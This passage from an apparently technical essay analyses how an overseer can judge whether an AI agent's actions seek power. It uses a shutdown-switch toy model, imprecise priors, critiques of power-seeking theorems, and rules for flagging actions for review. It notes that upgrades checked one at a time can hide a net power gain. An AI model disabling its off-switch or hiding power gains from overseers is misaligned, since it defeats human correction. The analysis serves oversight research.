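| Upgrade | Change in power | Range | Verdict |
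|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.4 − 0.7t | −0.09 to 0.33 | prior-dependent |
| Second | 0.7t − 0.3 | −0.23 to 0.19 | prior-dependent |
| Both | 0.1 | 0.1 | more power |

The verdicts on the single upgrades stay the same if we account for the agent's freedom to accept or refuse the second one, as POWER does. An overseer who checked each upgrade as it came would find no definite gain in power, although the agent gains 0.1 under every prior by accepting both. To find this gain, she has to compare accepting both upgrades with refusing both. She should use the priors she held before the first upgrade, because accepting an upgrade reveals something about what the agent wants.

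## Using a verdict that depends on the prior

An evaluator can still say a lot when some priors imply that an action seeks more power than the baseline and others don't. An overseer may also have to decide what to do before anyone settles which prior is right.

### Where the verdict changes

Disable the switch scores 1 − t and Shut down scores t, so Disable the switch seeks more power exactly when t is below 1/2. That is, an agent gains power by disabling its switch unless its goal probably favors being off. This condition holds whatever set of priors the evaluator started with, and anyone with a view about t can use it to reach a verdict.

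The label "prior-dependent" is much less informative. It applies when t ranges from 0.1 to 0.7, where the two scores can differ by as much as 0.8, and also when t ranges from 0.49 to 0.51, where they differ by at most 0.02.

| Comparison | Power difference | Positive if a, b and c are equally likely and | Positive in general if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disable minus Shut down | 1 − 2t | t is below 1/2 | "off" has probability below 1/2 |
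| Disable minus Keep | 2/3 − 5t/3 | t is below 2/5 | b and c together are likelier than "off" |
| Coin flip minus Shut down | 1/2 − t | t is below 1/2 | "off" has probability below 1/2 |
| Coin flip minus Keep | 1/6 − 2t/3 | t is below 1/4 | "off" and a together have probability below 1/2 |

The last column is safer to report because it doesn't assume an even split among a, b and c. With many goals there is no single crossing point, but the evaluator can list which goals favour each action and by how much. One action then has more power than the other if its total gains exceed its total losses, with each weighted by the probability of the goal.

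### Weights on the priors

Some readers will still want one answer. If every t from 0.1 to 0.7 is equally likely, Disable the switch is ahead of Shut down with probability 0.4/0.6, or two thirds. But we could just as well spread the weight evenly over the odds on "off", which run from 1/9 to 7/3 in the same range, and then the probability is only 0.4.

The average scores change too. Weighting t evenly gives an average t of 0.4, which puts Disable the switch ahead by 0.2. Weighting the odds evenly gives an average t of about 0.506, which puts Shut down ahead by 0.01. Either weighting reduces the set to a single prior.

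In the online discussion *Maximality seems asymmetrical and losing information?*, one participant considers a weather forecast with a low probability of 10% and a high one of 40%. The participant thinks the forecaster should either combine these into one number or state the conditions under which each applies. With no opinion about those conditions, the participant would weight the two numbers equally and get 25%. Another participant replies that this is an objection to imprecise probabilities themselves, not to maximality. For t, weighting the two ends equally gives 0.4 again, with no better justification than before. It is more useful to ask for the conditions, which a crossing point supplies.

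Some distribution over all goal priors might be neutral enough to settle a verdict that depends on the prior. Any such distribution can assign a probability to the set of priors that favour one state over another, because that set is measurable. For a given goal, a state's optimal value is the largest of finitely many linear functions of the rewards, one for each fixed policy, so it is a measurable function of the goal. The difference between two states' payoffs is measurable for the same reason. The power difference under a prior is the average of that function, so the set of priors that make it positive is also measurable.

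Choosing a distribution over priors is harder. When rewards vary continuously, the space of goal priors has infinitely many dimensions and no uniform distribution. One way to generate a random prior is to draw a goal with uniform rewards and take the prior that is certain of that goal. The chance that this prior favours a state equals the chance that a random goal does, so a single uniform prior over goals determines the result.

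We could also use a Dirichlet process, which draws random priors around a chosen centre. These priors average to the centre, so the average power difference equals the power difference under the centre, which we still had to choose. The priors are also always discrete, so the process never draws a continuous one.

With the four all-or-nothing goals, a uniform distribution over priors does exist. The priors form a tetrahedron, and those with t above 1/2 fill a smaller tetrahedron at the "off" corner. The smaller tetrahedron's sides are half as long, so it has an eighth of the volume. Disable the switch is therefore ahead under the other 7/8 of priors. Other Dirichlet distributions centred on the even prior can give any share between 3/4 and 1, depending on how tightly they cluster around it. If we split "off" into seven outcomes and again weight all priors uniformly, the share falls to about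 9%.

### Counting relabelled priors

Turner and colleagues avoid choosing a distribution over all priors by comparing each prior only with its own relabelled copies, the same kind of count that favoured Disable the switch by three to one. They say that one state has at least as much power as another for *most* priors if, for every starting prior, at least as many of its copies give the first state strictly more power than the second as give it strictly less.

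With all-or-nothing goals, Disable the switch beats Shut down by at least three to one across the relabellings of a prior. Shut down wins only when "off" has more than half of the probability. At most one outcome can have that much, and only a quarter of the relabellings move it to "off". If no outcome has more than half, Shut down wins under none of the relabellings.

According to a footnote in the paper, such results hold only for pairs of states. The copies that favour the winner of one comparison need not favour the winner of another. For example, among the four priors that are each certain of a different outcome, Keep the switch beats Shut down by one to zero, and the two actions tie under the other three priors. Disable the switch beats Keep the switch by two to one. The first win comes from the agent that wants a, and the second from the agents that want b or c, so none of the four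 priors ranks the actions in the order Disable, Keep, Shut down without a tie.

"Most priors" would ordinarily mean a large share of all priors. The count doesn't show this directly, because it never compares priors of different shapes. But suppose a distribution over priors gives equal weight to all relabelled copies of the same prior. Within each group of copies, at least as many priors favour the winning state as favour the other, so a prior drawn from that distribution is at least as likely to favour the winning state as the other.

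But some copies may be likelier than others, as Turner and colleagues grant, and the result depends on their weights. If the prior that favours "off" has weight w and the other three copies share the rest, Disable the switch wins with probability 1 − w. The three-to-one result assumes w = 1/4. Designers who think they have a better than even chance of building an agent that wants to be off would set w above 1/2, which reverses the result.

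Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, asks what the count could show about behaviour. If an agent is unsure about its rewards, its own probabilities already reflect this, so it has no reason to care what relabelled probabilities would favour. The count would matter if designers or environments could easily have produced an agent with relabelled goals instead. Thorstad replies that this assumes designers are poor at shaping rewards, which needs an argument.

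He gives the example of an agent that can help an old lady, mug her, insult her or murder her. If the four acts have different moral values, an act other than helping has the highest value in three quarters of the ways to reassign those values among the acts. This is no reason to expect harm from an agent with even a moderate understanding of morality and some motivation to act on it.

Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this. They suspect that designers may find it hard to specify rewards that don't encourage bad power-seeking, even if they try. In a later paper that Thorstad quotes, Turner and Prasad Tadepalli speculate that different reward settings would train different internal goals, and that most settings would therefore produce agents that tend to seek power. Thorstad objects that this speculation goes well beyond what they have proved.

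Thorstad seems right that the count can't predict behaviour without evidence about training. It still describes the environment, by showing which state offers more when no outcome is special. An evaluator who reports the count should also list the outcomes, because splitting "off" into seven outcomes puts Shut down ahead by seven to three in the count among certain priors.

### Objections to leaving the verdict open

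An evaluator who has no good weights can leave the verdict open, as maximality does. Many people think this makes maximality a poor guide to choice. A recent debate concerns Anthony DiGiovanni's argument that impartial altruists can't justifiably prefer one strategy to another, because their probabilities are too imprecise and maximality leaves the strategies unranked. A competition for replies drew 76 essays (Aldred and Tremlett, *Results*, 2026). EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026) lists many of them, including *A Note Against the Maximality Rule*.

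*Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* (Vinding, 2026) started a long exchange. Vinding imagines a group who will be tortured for life. We can do nothing or take an action whose expected effect lies anywhere between preventing all of the torture and adding a nanosecond to it. Maximality permits doing nothing, because one prior slightly favours it.

If a little evidence then rules out the extra nanosecond, maximality requires us to act, although much stronger evidence may have made no difference before. The edge of the set is also vague, so there may be no fact about whether we have reached that point. Vinding adds that we can't rule out every strange possibility, such as that we live in a simulation. If allowing for these possibilities adds even one dissenting prior to the set, maximality can't rank taking ordinary safety precautions above ignoring them.

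The same pattern occurs with power scores. If t ranges from 0.1 to 0.51, the power of Disable the switch minus the power of Shut down can be anywhere from −0.02 to 0.8, so the verdict is prior-dependent. If we lower the upper limit on t to 0.49, Disable the switch has more power under every prior in the set.

The objection that maximality permits too much doesn't apply here, because classifying an action as prior-dependent doesn't permit it. One counterexample should also be enough to reject a claim about every prior, because it makes the claim false. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen, one of the competition's judges, makes the related point in Aldred and Tremlett that maximality is supposed to determine whether one option should be weakly preferred to another, which seems to be a yes-or-no question.

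Two other objections depend on choice. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues from a series of bets, but an evaluator can avoid the corresponding mistake by comparing whole plans, as we saw. Elliott Thornley objects in his winning essay that maximality can select an action that is best under no prior, as it did with Coin flip. This can't happen when the evaluator compares only an action and its baseline.

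The problem of vague edges remains, because a tiny change in the limit on t can change the label. But moving the limit from 0.49 to 0.51 only lowers the smallest power difference from 0.02 to −0.02, and the crossing point stays at 1/2. If an evaluator reports these numbers along with the label, readers can see how little else has changed when the label changes.

Vinding would replace the label with a degree. One formula he tries, without firmly endorsing it, divides the difference between the midpoints of two options' ranges by the sum of their half-widths. For Disable the switch against Shut down, this is (0.6 − 0.4)/(0.3 + 0.3), or 1/3.

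Because the formula uses only the two ranges, adding the same consequences to both options can reverse the result. In an example from the comments, four priors give option A expected values of 1, −1, −1 and −1, and option B values of 0, 0, 0 and −2. A's range has the higher midpoint. If we add −1, −1, 1 and 1 to both, B's range has the higher midpoint, although the difference between A and B is unchanged under every prior. Vinding answers that such reversals happen only where maximality gives no ranking, and that people may reasonably disagree about whether the shared consequences should matter.

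Jesse Clifton, another judge, would start from the midpoint of the differences, which for Disable the switch minus Shut down is 0.2. Shared consequences cancel out, but he notes that this rule can produce cycles. Suppose three priors give these scores:

| Action | First prior | Second prior | Third prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

A minus B ranges from −0.3 to 0.4, so A is ahead by 0.05 at the midpoint. B is ahead of C by the same amount, and C is ahead of A by 0.25.

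One commenter doubts that any such formula can work, arguing that a prior belongs to the set only because our information fails to exclude it, so it doesn't matter that most of the set favours A or that a prior lies near one end. Vinding replies that if we can tell plausible priors from implausible ones, we can probably make finer distinctions too. That may be true, but an evaluator who can make finer distinctions should report them as weights instead of using the midpoint of a range.

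### When to flag an action

An overseer often can't leave the question open, because the agent is about to act. Suppose she can flag an action for review, which prevents any gain in power but gives her a loss of 1. Without a review, her loss is 3 for each unit of power the agent gains over the baseline. If she knew the right prior, she would flag an action whenever its power difference was above 1/3. With Shut down as the baseline, she would flag Disable the switch when t was below 1/3, although the action gains power for any t below 1/2.

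If she has only a set of priors, the most she can lose by not flagging is 3 times the upper bound of the power difference. If she wants to minimize her worst-case loss, she should flag an action when that upper bound is above 1/3. In general, the threshold is the loss from a review divided by the loss per unit of unreviewed power.

For t between 0.1 and 0.7, only Disable the switch (0.8) and Coin flip (0.4) have upper bounds above this threshold, so she flags those two. Planning for the worst is easier to defend here than it was when we measured power, because she is making a choice.

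She might prefer to minimise her largest possible regret. If an action may gain no power, her regret from flagging it could be as high as 1, the loss from a wasted review. Her regret from not flagging it could be as high as 3 times the upper bound, minus the 1 she saved by skipping the review. These are equal when the upper bound is 2/3, so the threshold for such actions doubles to 2/3, and she flags only Disable the switch.

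Sometimes the harm from missing an action that seeks power is fixed, whatever the size of the gain, and so is the harm from a false alarm. When the verdict depends on the prior, the overseer could make either mistake, so to limit the worst case she should flag the action if a miss is worse. If a false alarm is worse, perhaps because a flag shuts down equipment that patients depend on, she should flag an action only if its lower bound is above zero.

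The upper bound is a useful test only if the set of priors is fairly narrow. The table gives the upper bound of each action's power difference from Shut down for contamination sets around the even prior.

| Action | ε = 0 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disable the switch | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Keep the switch | 0.25 | 0.325 | 0.40 | 0.625 | 1.00 |
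| Coin flip | 0.25 | 0.275 | 0.30 | 0.375 | 0.50 |

With a threshold of 1/3, the overseer flags Keep the switch once ε is above 1/9 and Coin flip once ε is above 1/3. When ε = 1, the upper bound is the most an agent with any single goal could gain, so an action passes only if no goal, however strange, would let an agent gain more than 1/3 from it. She would flag nearly everything that leaves the agent running. Reviewing the flagged actions would take as much work as reviewing every action, and the flags wouldn't show her where to look first.

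Changing the baseline helps her tell Disable the switch from Keep the switch, but raising the threshold doesn't, because both actions have an upper bound of 1. With Keep the switch as the baseline and every prior allowed, the upper bound is 1 for Disable the switch, 1/2 for Coin flip and 0 for Shut down.

But suppose another action leaves open everything that Keep the switch does and also lets the agent finish a jigsaw puzzle and stop there. The action's power difference is the probability that the agent wants the finished puzzle. Its upper bound is still 1, because one prior assigns this a probability of 1. To let the action pass, the overseer must exclude every prior that puts the probability above 1/3, and she needs evidence about the agent's goals to do so.
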